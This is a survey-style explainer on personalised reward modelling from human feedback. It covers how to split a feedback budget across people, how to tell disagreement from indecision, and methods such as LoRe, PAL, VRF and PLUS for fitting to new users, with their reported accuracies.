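Kang's training users keep making choices indefinitely, but most real users make too few for a system to learn each person's preferences separately. The system has to rely on what it has learned from other people's choices.

Park and colleagues study this situation and pool everyone's feedback to fit the features and weights. They assume that users' weights span the whole space, which for a finite group is the same as Kang's full-rank condition.

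Community Alignment has 3,603 people. If each description has 4,096 numbers, a separate reward model for each person would require about 14.8 million numbers in total. A shared model with ten linear features needs about 41,000 numbers for the features and 36,000 for everyone's weights, roughly 190 times fewer in total.

Diversity can matter even for the training users, because pooled fitting controls only their average error. If the average extra loss among 1,000 people is 0.001, one person could have an extra loss of 1 and everyone else none. This can happen when only that person values some feature, because the system has to learn the feature from their few choices. If many people give the feature some weight, the system can learn it from all of their choices.

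When there is too little feedback to estimate personal weights, Park and colleagues propose grouping users into clusters and learning one reward model per cluster. Each model is then trained on more data, but everyone in a cluster gets the same reward, even if their preferences differ.

### What this means for newcomers

The regret in Kang's theorems is an average over the training users, weighted by how often each appears. The average can reach zero only if every training user's regret does, however rare that user is. New users aren't part of the average, so the theorems don't directly apply to them.

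Part of the guarantee carries over to a new user who meets Zhang, Lee and colleagues' requirement that the new user's weights be a combination of the training users' weights. A model that gives every training user exactly the right rewards also gives the new user the right rewards, once the system has that user's weights.

But a model can have zero regret on the training users even when its estimates of their rewards are wrong. Suppose the gap is 1 and the model's reward for every response is off by up to 0.4 for each training user. Errors that small can't change anyone's best response, so regret is zero. In the three-feature population, the training users had weights (1, 0.5, 0) or (1, −0.5, 0). A newcomer who likes spiritual content much more might have weights (1, 1.5, 0), which equal twice the first set of weights minus the second. The error in the newcomer's reward can therefore reach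 2 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is enough to reverse the order of two responses whose rewards differ by 1. This problem shrinks as more data makes the training users' estimated rewards more accurate.

The loss doesn't fade for a newcomer who values formality, because the training users' choices carry no information about that feature. Suppose the newcomer's weight on formality is 1, and each prompt has two candidate replies, one formal and one not, that are otherwise identical. If the features can't distinguish the replies, the system picks the wrong one half the time and loses an average of 0.5 per prompt. After 1,000 prompts, the total regret is about 500, while the natural logarithm of 1,000 is only 6.9. Missing diversity therefore harms this person far more than the log T theorem describes.

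If the system relearns its features from the newcomer's choices, the newcomer becomes a training user and the fixed ceiling applies to them too. Until then, the developer cannot detect the problem by monitoring the training users, because their regret is zero whether or not the model has learned formality.

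## How should a feedback budget be spread over people?

A developer who can pay for 10,000 comparisons could ask 10,000 people for one each, or 100 people for 100 each. Barreto and colleagues concluded that the budget should be spread over as many people as possible. Research on shared features instead supports collecting more comparisons from each person. For example, the √(r/n) term in the task-diversity bound shrinks only when each training user makes more choices.

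The two conclusions concern different goals. Collecting one choice per person is the best way to measure how well a given model suits a population, but to learn the features on which people differ, a system needs several choices from the same person.

### Why more people help

Suppose t training users make n choices each, and a model has some loss on every choice. The training loss is the average over these choices, and the true loss is the average over the whole population. Barreto and colleagues rescale the loss to run from 0 to 1. For any model fixed in advance, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

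gap between the two losses ≤ (1/(3t)) × (g + √(g² + 18gt × (V_within/n + V_between)))

where g = ln(2/δ). The bound contains two variances:

- V_within measures how much the loss varies from one choice to the next for the same person, averaged over people.
- V_between measures how much people differ in their average loss. It is large if the model predicts some people's choices well and other people's badly.

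More choices per person reduce only the first variance. If 100 people answer an unlimited number of questions, the developer learns exactly how well the model suits those 100, but a different 100 people would give a different average. So when t is fixed, some error remains however many choices each person makes. Adding people reduces the effect of both variances, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√t even if each person makes only one choice.

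With a fixed budget of k = t × n choices, the main part of the bound is proportional to the square root of (V_within + n × V_between)/k. This is smallest when n = 1. The table shows the bound for 10,000 choices at 95% confidence, assuming V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01.

| Training users | Choices each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
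| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |

Collecting unlimited choices from the same 100 people would lower the third figure only to 0.042. If the model served everyone equally well, V_between would be zero and how the budget is split would matter much less.

### What the bound leaves out

A small gap doesn't mean that the model is good. A model that always predicts 50% has the same loss on every choice, so its training loss equals its true loss for any sample of people.

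Barreto and colleagues' second result is more relevant, because it compares the trained model with the best model available. The bound keeps the same form, but g becomes ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every candidate closely. The advice to collect one choice per person depends on g staying the same as users join. But if the system stores separate weights for each training user, ln N grows roughly in proportion to the number of users, so doubling the users also roughly doubles g, which cancels the benefit of adding them.

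Barreto and colleagues avoid this by treating adaptation as part of the model. Each time the model predicts a person's choice, it first draws a fresh set of that person's choices and fits the weights to them, so only the shared features count towards N. But each training user must supply those extra choices, which the budget k = t × n doesn't include.

Counting the choices used for adaptation changes the best split. Suppose adaptation takes 30 choices per person, and each person makes n more for training the features. With the variances above, the best n is √(30 × 0.04/0.01), or about 11, so each person makes 41 choices in total. A budget of 10,000 choices would then cover about 244 people.

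### One choice per person hides disagreement

When each person makes only one choice, knowing who made it adds nothing. An even split between two responses could then come from indecision or from firm disagreement, as in the 51-to-49 example earlier. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds the possibility that everyone would answer "neither" or "no difference" if the form didn't make them pick one.

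Personalisation helps only if people firmly disagree. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based on anonymous forced choices, however many it uses, can tell whether people firmly disagree, are undecided, or would rather not choose. Asking the same person the same question twice reveals firm disagreement. If half the people firmly prefer each response, two different people give different answers half the time, but one person asked twice always gives the same answer. If everyone is undecided, the answers differ half the time in both cases. Identifying people who would rather not choose requires a form that lets them decline.

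They suggest collecting anonymous choices by default and repeated choices from a smaller group. In their simulations, 512 anonymous choices per question were not enough to decide whether to personalise, average out the noise or ask for more information. Adding up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an option to abstain made the decision reliable. The simulations assume that a person's two answers are independent once their underlying taste is fixed. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are.

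*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that pairs of choices by the same person, even on different prompts, are enough to estimate how much people's rewards vary. It also proves that a broad class of standard estimators can't do this from anonymous data.

### How many choices does each person need?

Detecting disagreement is easier than learning the features behind it. A system might use ten features and fit separate weights to each person. If someone makes only one choice, some weights will explain it under almost any ten features, so the choice gives no reason to prefer one set of features to another.

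*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) finds exactly when this changes for yes-or-no tasks with noise-free answers. With r linear features, r + 1 answers per task are never enough, because any features can fit them perfectly with suitable weights. With r + 2 answers, the wrong features sometimes fail to fit, so an algorithm can choose the features that fail to fit the fewest people's answers. This result allows for any distribution of questions, so it is stricter than the result about pairs of choices, which assumes a particular link between rewards and choices.

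The minimum of 12 answers per person is far from practical. With ten features, inputs of 4,096 numbers and a target error of 10%, the formula for 12 answers per person gives about 10²² people, even with its unknown constant set to one. With a few thousand answers per person, the number of people needed falls to something on the order of 4,096. A new user also has to give many more than 12 answers before the system can estimate their weights accurately.

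*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) finds a similar limit for a different model of taste. Each person has an ideal item, described by d numbers, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Everyone shares a measure of distance, which the system has to learn. If each person makes d comparisons or fewer, the system can learn nothing about this measure, even from infinitely many people. Each new person adds d unknowns, so any measure of distance can fit all the answers with some choice of ideal items.

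This result assumes that the items have no special structure. If many items fall into groups that vary in only a few ways, people can compare items within one group at a time. The system learns how to measure distance within each group and then combines the results. This takes far fewer comparisons per person, so choosing which items to compare can partly make up for having few answers from each person.

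An older analysis asks for more than the bare minimum. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, whose journal version appeared in 2016, bound the error on a new task drawn from the same population as the training tasks. Leaving out constants and a small confidence term, and with inputs scaled to length one and spread evenly over d dimensions, the bound is

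extra loss ≤ B × (r/√t + √(r/(dn)))

where B limits the size of the weights. The first term is the cost of learning the features, and it disappears as tasks are added. The second is the cost of fitting a task's weights, and it remains even with infinitely many tasks. The factor d in the second term doesn't mean that longer inputs make learning easier, because B has to grow with √d. Maurer and colleagues conclude that the number of examples per task must "well outnumber" the shared features. In their analysis, n is also the number of examples from the new task, so part of this requirement falls on the new user.

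This bound is loose too. With ten features, unlimited training users and 1,000 noise-free choices each, it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 50%, the same as guessing.

| Goal | Choices needed from each person |
|---|---|
| Estimate how well a fixed model suits the population | 1 |
| Tell firm disagreement from indecision | 2 |
| Learn r shared features from noise-free answers | At least r + 2 in Aliakbarpour and colleagues' setting |
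| Estimate a person's weights accurately | Many times r |

A reasonable rule is to recruit as many people as possible while keeping the number of answers per person above the number of features. Zhang, Lee and colleagues estimate that each person must supply r + rd/t answers, where r is the number of features, d is the length of each input and t is the number of people. With ten features, inputs of 4,096 numbers and a budget of 100,000 answers, the developer could recruit up to about 5,900 people and ask each for 17 answers. With more people than that, each would supply too few. A budget below about 41,000 answers would be too small however it was divided. These figures ignore constants, so the true requirements could be much higher.

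### An experiment with 13 planted features

Barreto and colleagues tested their approach on simulated users whose tastes they controlled. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs and the number of its words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 8,192 possible users. A user always prefers the response with the higher total score, so the choices contain no noise.

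The probability p that a user likes any given feature controls how much users agree. Tastes vary most at p = 0.5 and become more uniform as p approaches 1. Unless stated otherwise, p was 0.7 and there were 60 training users. The researchers measured accuracy on 500 new users drawn from the same population.

The *reward-feature model* starts from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, and replaces its final layer with one that produces several features, usually 32, instead of a single reward. The model isn't given the 13 planted features, so it has to learn useful ones from the training users' choices. Few-shot adaptation then gives each new user their own weights for these features.

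| Choices from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one common reward) | 62.6% |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five choices or fewer, the personal weights predicted worse than the common reward. Ten choices gave a clear improvement, and most of the benefit came within the first 30. A system could therefore start with the common reward and switch to personal weights once it has enough choices.

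Accuracy also rose as the number of training users increased from 20 to 100. This agrees with the theory, but it doesn't test how to divide a fixed budget, because more users also meant more data. The researchers lengthened training in proportion to the number of users, so that each made about the same number of choices. In the standard setup, 60 users made 192,000 training choices, or 3,200 each, far more than one per person.

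More people also improve coverage, as measured by the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix. When users like and dislike each feature equally often, this eigenvalue is 1 for the whole population. For a random sample, it is typically around 0.05 with 20 users, 0.3 with 60 and 0.45 with 100. The gain in accuracy could come from better coverage, the larger sample of people or the extra data.

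Disagreement hurt the common reward much more than the personalised reward-feature model. At p = 0.5, likes and dislikes cancel out on average, which leaves almost no signal for training a common reward. The reward-feature model with at least 32 features lost almost no accuracy at that setting.

**Features learned without user labels.** Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices without recording who made them. They then froze its 1,024 internal features and fitted personal weights to ten choices from each new user. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as the unadapted model's 62.6% and well below the reward-feature model's 70.5%.

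They conclude that features learned without distinguishing users don't capture how tastes vary. That is plausible, since training a model to predict the average choice does little to make it represent a feature that some people like and others dislike. But the comparison also changes the number of weights. Ten choices had to determine 1,024 weights for the pooled model and 32 for the other. A fairer test would reduce the pooled model's features to 32 before adapting them.

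Two versions of Park and colleagues' method, which train part of a neural network together with the new users' weights, reached 55.4% and 52.4% with ten choices and no more than 57.1% with 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given a user's ten choices as examples in the prompt. Both models date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

Finally, the researchers replaced the simulated users with existing reward models, which reflect the pooled tastes of real people. They used eight reward models for one dataset and ten for another. In each test, they trained on all but one and then adapted to the one left out, using 50 choices. They kept only the comparisons on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat the common reward in most cases, even though it had learned from only seven or nine reward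 models.

### Should training users mirror the population?

A developer has to decide whom to ask for feedback, as well as how many people. A representative sample contains each kind of person in proportion to their share of the population. A sample chosen for coverage includes enough people of each kind for the developer to learn what they care about, which means oversampling people with rare tastes.

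Barreto and colleagues separated these aims in one experiment by fixing p at 0.65 for the new users and varying it for the training users. The mismatch made both models less accurate, but the common reward lost much more accuracy, especially when the training users' tastes were evenly split. A common reward reflects the average taste of the training users, so it becomes less accurate when that average differs from the new users'. A personalised model takes its weights from the new user and mainly needs training users who differ on every feature.

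Zero-shot transfer therefore favours a representative sample, while few-shot adaptation favours coverage. These aims conflict in the earlier population, where 90% of users like spiritual content (a weight of 0.5) and 10% dislike it (−0.5).

| | Representative sample (90:10) | Balanced sample (50:50) |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on spiritual content | 0.4 | 0 |
| Smallest eigenvalue for the two features | 0.077 | 0.25 |
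| 1/ν | 13 | 4 |

The balanced sample improves the guarantee for learning the features by a factor of about three. But if the system gave new users the average weights from that sample, it would ignore spiritual content, which 90% of new users like.

The developer can avoid this by using the balanced sample twice. The system first learns the features from it. Then, to calculate the starting weights for new users, it counts each majority member 1.8 times and each minority member 0.2 times, which restores the average of 0.4. Pollsters routinely correct their samples this way. The correction makes the average less precise, about as reliable as one from a representative sample 39% smaller. Changing how much minority users count while the system is still learning the features is a different technique, with different effects.

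For very rare tastes, a representative sample may contain nobody to learn from. If one person in 1,000 has a certain taste, a random sample of 300 people will include nobody with it 74% of the time. That chance falls to 22% for a sample of 1,500, the size of PRISM, and to 3% for a sample of 3,603, the size of Community Alignment. Even the largest of these samples would include only three or four people with the taste on average.

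Oversampling requires some way to find these people. Recruiters usually know age, nationality or religion, which are only rough guides to what someone wants from a chatbot. A sample can cover every demographic group and still miss a taste that is rare in all of them.

### What role do the training users have?

The right sample of people also depends on why the developer wants their feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who supply the feedback.

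Under the *extension* model, annotators apply the developer's own standards to more cases than the developer has time to judge. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when selecting annotators. Annotators don't need to be representative or diverse for this purpose.

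Under the *evidence* model, annotators help the developer find something out. A representative sample is the natural choice for learning what a community finds offensive. Coyne argues for diverse annotators when the question is whether a response could harm someone, because people in different situations notice different harms. Some factual questions are better put to experts.

Under the *authority* model, annotators have a right to settle the matter, much like a small legislature. Coyne argues that they can claim this right only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Diversity may still matter as a supplement, to give small groups some influence.

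| Question | Role Coyne recommends | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, possibly with evidence about customers | People who share the developer's standards |
| Is it offensive to repeat a slur from a song? | Evidence about community views | A representative sample |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge |
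| Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | Authority | A random, representative sample |

Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, because a single pool of annotators can't serve all these purposes. A developer who mixes the roles might recruit people with varied views and then lose that variety by removing those who disagree with the majority, or by averaging everyone's answers into a single score. Removing dissenters shrinks the second-moment matrix along the directions in which people differ.

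A personalised model uses its training users as evidence about which features people care about, so those users should cover a wide range of people. A new user's own choices can then determine how much each feature should matter to them. Without those choices, the system needs evidence about the population, and a representative sample is the better guide. On questions that call for authority, such as political controversies, adapting to each user may be inappropriate even if it would predict their choices well.

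### Evidence from pooling whole models

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) extends the idea of varied contributors by asking people for trained models instead of choices. Feng, Wang and colleagues contacted 236 researchers and obtained 61 language models from academic labs. They combined up to 32 of these using 14 methods, such as sending each question to the most suitable model, letting models revise one another's answers, and merging their parameters. Average performance on their benchmarks rose by 28.8% as the number of models grew from 2 to 32.

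Another comparison used only pools of eight models, to separate the effect of diversity from that of size. Across four kinds of diversity, the most diverse pool performed an average of 13.8% better than the least diverse.

| What varied in the pool of eight | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Countries the models came from | 18.8% |
| Institutions the models came from | 18.0% |
| Number of distinct models, from eight copies of one to eight different ones | 14.5% |
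| Measured diversity of the models' answers | 3.8% |

The third row is the closest parallel to the budget question, since it compares one contributor counted eight times with eight contributors counted once each. The results for countries and institutions are harder to interpret because some of the improvement may reflect the quality of the models rather than their diversity. Feng and colleagues filled each pool from a ranking of the models by performance, so a mixed pool could include the best models from several places, while a pool from one university had to include that university's lower-ranked models. The effect was smallest in the comparison that measured diversity directly, using randomly drawn pools.

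The contributors were all academic researchers, and most of their models descend from a few families of base models. The benchmarks also don't measure how well a system adapts to a new person. But the study did recruit 30 people who had contributed nothing, and they made 2,250 blind comparisons between the combined system and a contributor's own model. They preferred the combined system 70.8% of the time and the single model 10.9%, and the rest were ties. The benefit of combining models therefore extends beyond the contributors, but the comparisons don't show how much of that benefit comes from diversity.

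Feng and colleagues also found that giving a few contributors a lot of influence can be risky. When two of the eight models were malicious, one method that picks a single model for each question lost up to 73% of its accuracy, because it sent most questions to a malicious model. Methods that combined answers from the whole pool showed no comparable loss.

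## How is a trained model fitted to a new user?

Fitting a trained model to a new user means estimating a small description of that person while the rest of the model stays frozen. Depending on the method, the description is a list of weights, a point in a space or a paragraph of text. These methods often beat a single common reward by a wide margin on simulated users, but most of the reported gains with real people are under three percentage points.

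### Weights over basis rewards

LoRe, the method of Bose, Xiong and colleagues, adapts a technique from recommender systems that infers a person's missing ratings from other people's. It takes the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each response and learns a layer that converts them into a few basis rewards, which serve as the shared features. After training, the basis rewards are frozen, and a new user's weights are the ones that minimise

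sum over the user's choices of ln(1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + … + w_Kd_K)))

where d₁ is the chosen response's score on the first basis reward minus the rejected response's score, and so on. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. Minimising this loss gives the user's actual choices the highest possible probability under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose there are two basis rewards, for spiritual content and practical advice. A new user gives the first a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, and makes three choices:

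| Choice | Chosen reply (spiritual, practical) | Rejected reply | Difference | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, −1 | 3w − 1 |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 2 | 2 − 3w |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 2w − 1 |

The first and third choices favour a high w, and the second favours a low one. The total loss is 2.75 at w = 0, 1.64 at 0.5, 1.54 at 0.7 and 1.75 at 1. It is lowest at about 0.70, so the system gives this person weights of 0.70 and 0.30. With those weights, the three choices have probabilities of about 75%, 48% and 60%.

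Three choices are weak evidence, though, because together they are only 1.1 times as probable with a weight of 0.70 as with 0.50. If the user had stopped after the first choice, the formula would have put all the weight on spiritual content, because raising w always makes that choice more probable. Overfitting like this may explain why the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues did worse than a common reward when it had five choices or fewer. With no choices at all, every set of weights fits equally well, so LoRe needs default weights from another source.

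*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the language model itself. One way to personalise a language model is to train an adapter, a set of extra parameters, for each user. In the paper's test setup, each private adapter has 4.19 million parameters. The paper's method, LINEUP, learns shared adapter components from other users and mixes them according to the new user's history and current request. It then fits only eight numbers to that user's history.

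They also measured how much private adapters have in common, and found that 32 directions from one group's adapters captured 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, measured by squared size. Random directions captured less than 1%. This supports the assumption that people share features. But the usefulness of a direction varied between requests from the same person, and these differences accounted for 61% and 83% of the variation on two tasks. A single fixed set of weights per person may therefore miss much of this variation.

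### Mixtures of ideal points

PAL, from Chen and colleagues, gives each person an ideal point and assumes that they prefer whichever response lies closer to it. During training, PAL learns a few prototype points and a map that determines which responses count as close, then freezes both. A new user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, so PAL only has to estimate the weights.

For example, suppose one prototype is a 50-word reply and the other a 200-word reply. A user with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 has an ideal length of 140 words, so they prefer a 120-word reply to a 180-word one. A weighted sum can't represent this taste if length is its only feature, because longer replies would always be better or always worse.

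Estimating the weights works much as it does in LoRe. If the map is linear, multiplying out the squared distances shows that the user's weights enter the reward gap as a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in a new user's estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes and m the number of choices. This matches the √(r/m) term in the task-diversity bound. In a second version, PAL-B, the ideal also depends on the prompt.

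The weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so a new user who wants 300 words gets an ideal point of 200 at most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest learning new prototypes as people arrive. LoRe restricts its weights in the same way, so it can't represent someone outside the range of its basis rewards.

### Encoders that read past choices

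LoRe and PAL solve a small optimisation problem for each new user. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a neural network called an encoder to convert a person's past choices into a vector. The reward model takes this vector as input along with each response. Both networks are frozen after training, so fitting a new user takes a single pass through the encoder.

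During training, VPL adds noise to the vectors, so the reward model has to give sensible rewards for vectors near those of the training users. This should help with new users. But Bose, Xiong and colleagues found that the vector barely changed as they added more choices. Three later papers, including theirs, tested VPL on new PRISM users and found it 0.2 to 2.8 points less accurate than a common reward.

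Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine an encoder with LoRe's weighted sum. Their method, VRF, fits a new user in three steps:

1. The encoder converts each past choice into an estimate of the person's taste, with a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is.
2. VRF averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If one choice suggests a value of 1 with a variance of 1, and another suggests 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.8.
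3. VRF compares the result with a learned reference distribution for each basis reward. The closer the match, the more weight that basis reward gets.

VRF also makes more cautious predictions when the basis rewards disagree. Suppose two basis rewards have equal weight, and one favours a response by 3 while the other opposes it by 1. The average gap is 1, which normally gives a probability of 73%, but VRF lowers the probability to 65%. On PRISM, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 points with VRF and 8.4 with a common reward. However, VRF makes the same adjustment for someone known to value both rewards equally, so the adjustment doesn't directly measure uncertainty about the user.

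The encoder is also fast. Once the language model has processed a user's past choices, VRF computes the weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that optimise the weights for each user take 83 to 114 milliseconds. Every user in the few-shot tests supplied at least one choice. For a user with none, an equal mixture of the reference distributions would be a natural default, because training keeps users' estimates close to it.

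### Learned starting points

Another way to avoid overreacting to a few choices is to start from good weights and change them only slightly. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns these starting weights. In each training round, it adjusts the weights to 10% of a training user's choices and tests them on the other 90%. It then changes the starting weights and the basis rewards so that the adjusted weights would have done better on that test. Users whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in these updates.

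For a new user, the system freezes the basis rewards and takes one or a few steps from the starting weights. Suppose the starting weight on spiritual content in the worked example is 0.30, where the slope of the loss for the three choices is about −2.0. With a step size of 0.05, one step moves the weight to 0.40, whereas full optimisation would move it to 0.70. A new user with no history gets the starting weights.

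When the researchers fitted each user's weights without the starting point, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the 64.2% achieved with a common reward.

It is less clear how much the step itself contributes. The reported settings for PRISM use the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the step size, here 0.001. Unless the basis rewards are very large, one step would hardly change any predictions. Part of MRM's gain may therefore come from a better common reward.

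### Written summaries

PLUS, from Nam and colleagues, represents a user with a short text summary. A language model writes the summary from the user's past conversations, and a reward model takes the summary and a response as input. Training alternates between teaching the language model, through reinforcement learning, to write summaries that lead to accurate predictions and teaching the reward model to use them. For a new user, both models stay frozen and the language model writes a new summary.

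Training the summariser matters because an untrained one often picks out the wrong details. In the test with cat and dog lovers, the untrained summariser described one user as preferring short, factual information and left out which animal the user liked.

PLUS can also learn from ordinary conversations in which the user never compared two responses. On one set of simulated users, it was 68.3% accurate with conversations alone and 69.4% with comparisons, while a single reward shared by all users scored 58.1%. Users can read and correct their summaries, so someone with no history could in principle write one from scratch.

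Nam and colleagues report that PLUS, their personalised reward model, reached 62.9% accuracy on PRISM, against 59.8% for a reward model shared by all users. The test used new conversations with people whose earlier conversations were in the training data. They say that PLUS and the other personalised reward models performed poorly on out-of-distribution users.

The summaries were more useful when Nam and colleagues gave them to larger language models. Summaries of 308 new PRISM users raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting their choices from 65.9% to 72.1%. But GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without the summaries, which was higher than GPT-4o's accuracy with them.

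When GPT-4o wrote responses for new PRISM users, those based on summaries beat its default responses in 72% of comparisons. But a reward model judged the comparisons using people's survey answers about what they value, and a model of this kind predicted only 62.6% of real choices on PRISM. The win rate is therefore weak evidence that the users would have preferred the responses based on summaries.

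### Adaptive questions

CAPE, the method of Bose, Li and colleagues, fits to a new user by asking about their preferences. It first learns how preferences correlate from complete profiles of training users, which record each person's preference on every criterion in a list, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. A new user's first predicted profile is the population average. Each answer then updates the predictions for criteria the system hasn't asked about, but doesn't change what it learned from the training users.

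Suppose a liking for detail has a correlation of 0.6 with a liking for worked examples. If a newcomer's liking for detail is two standard deviations above average, the best linear prediction is that their liking for worked examples is 1.2 standard deviations above average. CAPE usually picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the whole profile. In one case, a user who strongly rejected a conversational tone was next asked about formal definitions, while a user who wanted that tone was asked about humour. After five questions, a language model writes a response based on the predicted profile.

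Bose, Li and colleagues report 80.8% alignment with users' true preferences for their method, compared with 68.5% for a language model that learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over four kinds of task, with simulated users and GPT-4.1 as the judge. A score of 0% means the response was no better than a generic one, and 100% means it was as good as one written with the user's full profile.

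The population average alone scored 75.5%, so the five questions added about five points. The order of the questions mattered less than the learned correlations. Five well-chosen questions were about as useful as six random ones, but without the correlations, the score stayed close to that of the population average however many questions the system asked.

Unlike the other methods, CAPE needs complete user profiles as training data. Its questions also cover only the listed criteria, 15 per task in these experiments, so a new user who cares about something else has no way to tell the system.

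### What a newcomer meets first

Every method needs a default for people with no history. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) train one in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. In the main version of their method, P-RLHF, each training user's vector is the sum of a generic vector and a personal offset. The system places this vector in front of the text, as if it were an extra word. A new user gets only the generic vector.

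P-RLHF was trained on TL;DR, a dataset in which workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The training set had 23,292 comparisons from ten workers, and the test set had 11,373 from other workers, who had given the model no feedback. Using the generic vector for these new users, the model predicted which summary they preferred with 60.7% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for an ordinary reward model.

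This gain depended on how Li and colleagues trained the vector. They used each training choice twice, once with the person's own vector and once with the generic one. When they left out the second use, accuracy for new users fell to 57.1%, below the ordinary reward model's. This was probably because the generic vector had then been used only together with an offset.

PAL instead starts newcomers at the average of all training users. This can give a different result from training on pooled choices, because the average reflects how strongly users prefer one response over another. Suppose 80% of users have a reward gap of 1 in favour of response A, and 20% have a gap of 5 in favour of response B. The average gap favours B by 0.2. But if each user chooses once, about 59% of the choices are for A, so a reward trained on those choices favours A.

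Li and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model reproduces these vote shares if it can fit the data perfectly. A generic vector trained on pooled choices should behave similarly, so the model initially applies the majority's taste to new users. Averaging users' weights gives more influence to a minority with strong preferences, although LoRe and PAL limit this effect by requiring each user's weights to sum to one.

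### Reported results for new users

The table shows accuracy for new users on three datasets. In each case, the baseline is a single model trained on everyone's choices.

| Method | Dataset | Users | Choices from each new user | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, as first published | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe, as first published | TL;DR | Real | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
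| LoRe, as first published | PRISM | Real | About 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| PAL | TL;DR, relabelled by length | Simulated preferences | 10 | 91.6% | 55.4% |
| VRF | PRISM | Real | Varies | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| MRM | TL;DR | Real | 50 | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| MRM | PRISM | Real | About 3 conversations | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| P-RLHF | TL;DR | Real | 0 | 60.7% | 59.2% |

Two other teams reran LoRe on new PRISM users and found it slightly less accurate than a common reward. It scored 59.7% against 60.2% in the tests by Lee and colleagues, and 63.1% against 64.2% in *One Adapts to Any*. The table's gains with real people are all between 0.7 and 2.4 points, except for LoRe's original PRISM figure.

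The larger gains come from simulations in which new users closely resemble training users. In PAL's test, the researchers replaced the workers' real choices with a rule under which the majority prefers longer summaries and the minority prefers shorter ones. Every new user is therefore one of two types, and ten choices are enough to tell which. In the PersonalLLM test, nearly every simulated user follows only one of the same ten reward models. On similar simulated users, Lee and colleagues report 95.1% for VRF, against 90.5% for a common reward.

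Accuracies from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different underlying models and selected data differently. On real TL;DR choices, the baseline's accuracy ranges from 59.2% to 68.2% across papers, a spread several times larger than any method's gain on the same data.

Few-shot preference optimisation, which Singh, Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains on simulated people. According to *One Adapts to Any*, the method trains the language model itself to adapt to users, without a separate reward model. The paper that introduced the method claims in its title that training on synthetic preferences "elicits effective personalization to real users". By the logic of task diversity, this should work only to the extent that the simulated users differ on the features that real people care about.

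## Do the gains hold for real people?

Training on real people's feedback makes a reward model better at predicting new people's choices, but most of the improvement comes from tastes that people share. Fitting weights to each new person adds little, and it added nothing in the test that most directly isolates their effect. LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is unreliable because an error in its data preparation leaked the answers.

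### Separating shared and personal taste

A personalised reward model can beat an existing one for two reasons. It may have learned what each person likes, or only what these people like on average. Eldagla and colleagues tell the two apart by splitting each user's weights:

weights for user u = w̄ + δᵤ

The population part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the personal part, δᵤ, is user u's deviation from it. In the grief example, w̄ is (1, 1), the religious user's personal part is (2, 0) and the secular user's is (−2, 0). The algorithm learns the features and both parts together, with a separate penalty on each part to keep it from growing too large. Setting every personal part to zero leaves only w̄, and any resulting drop in accuracy measures how much personalisation helps.

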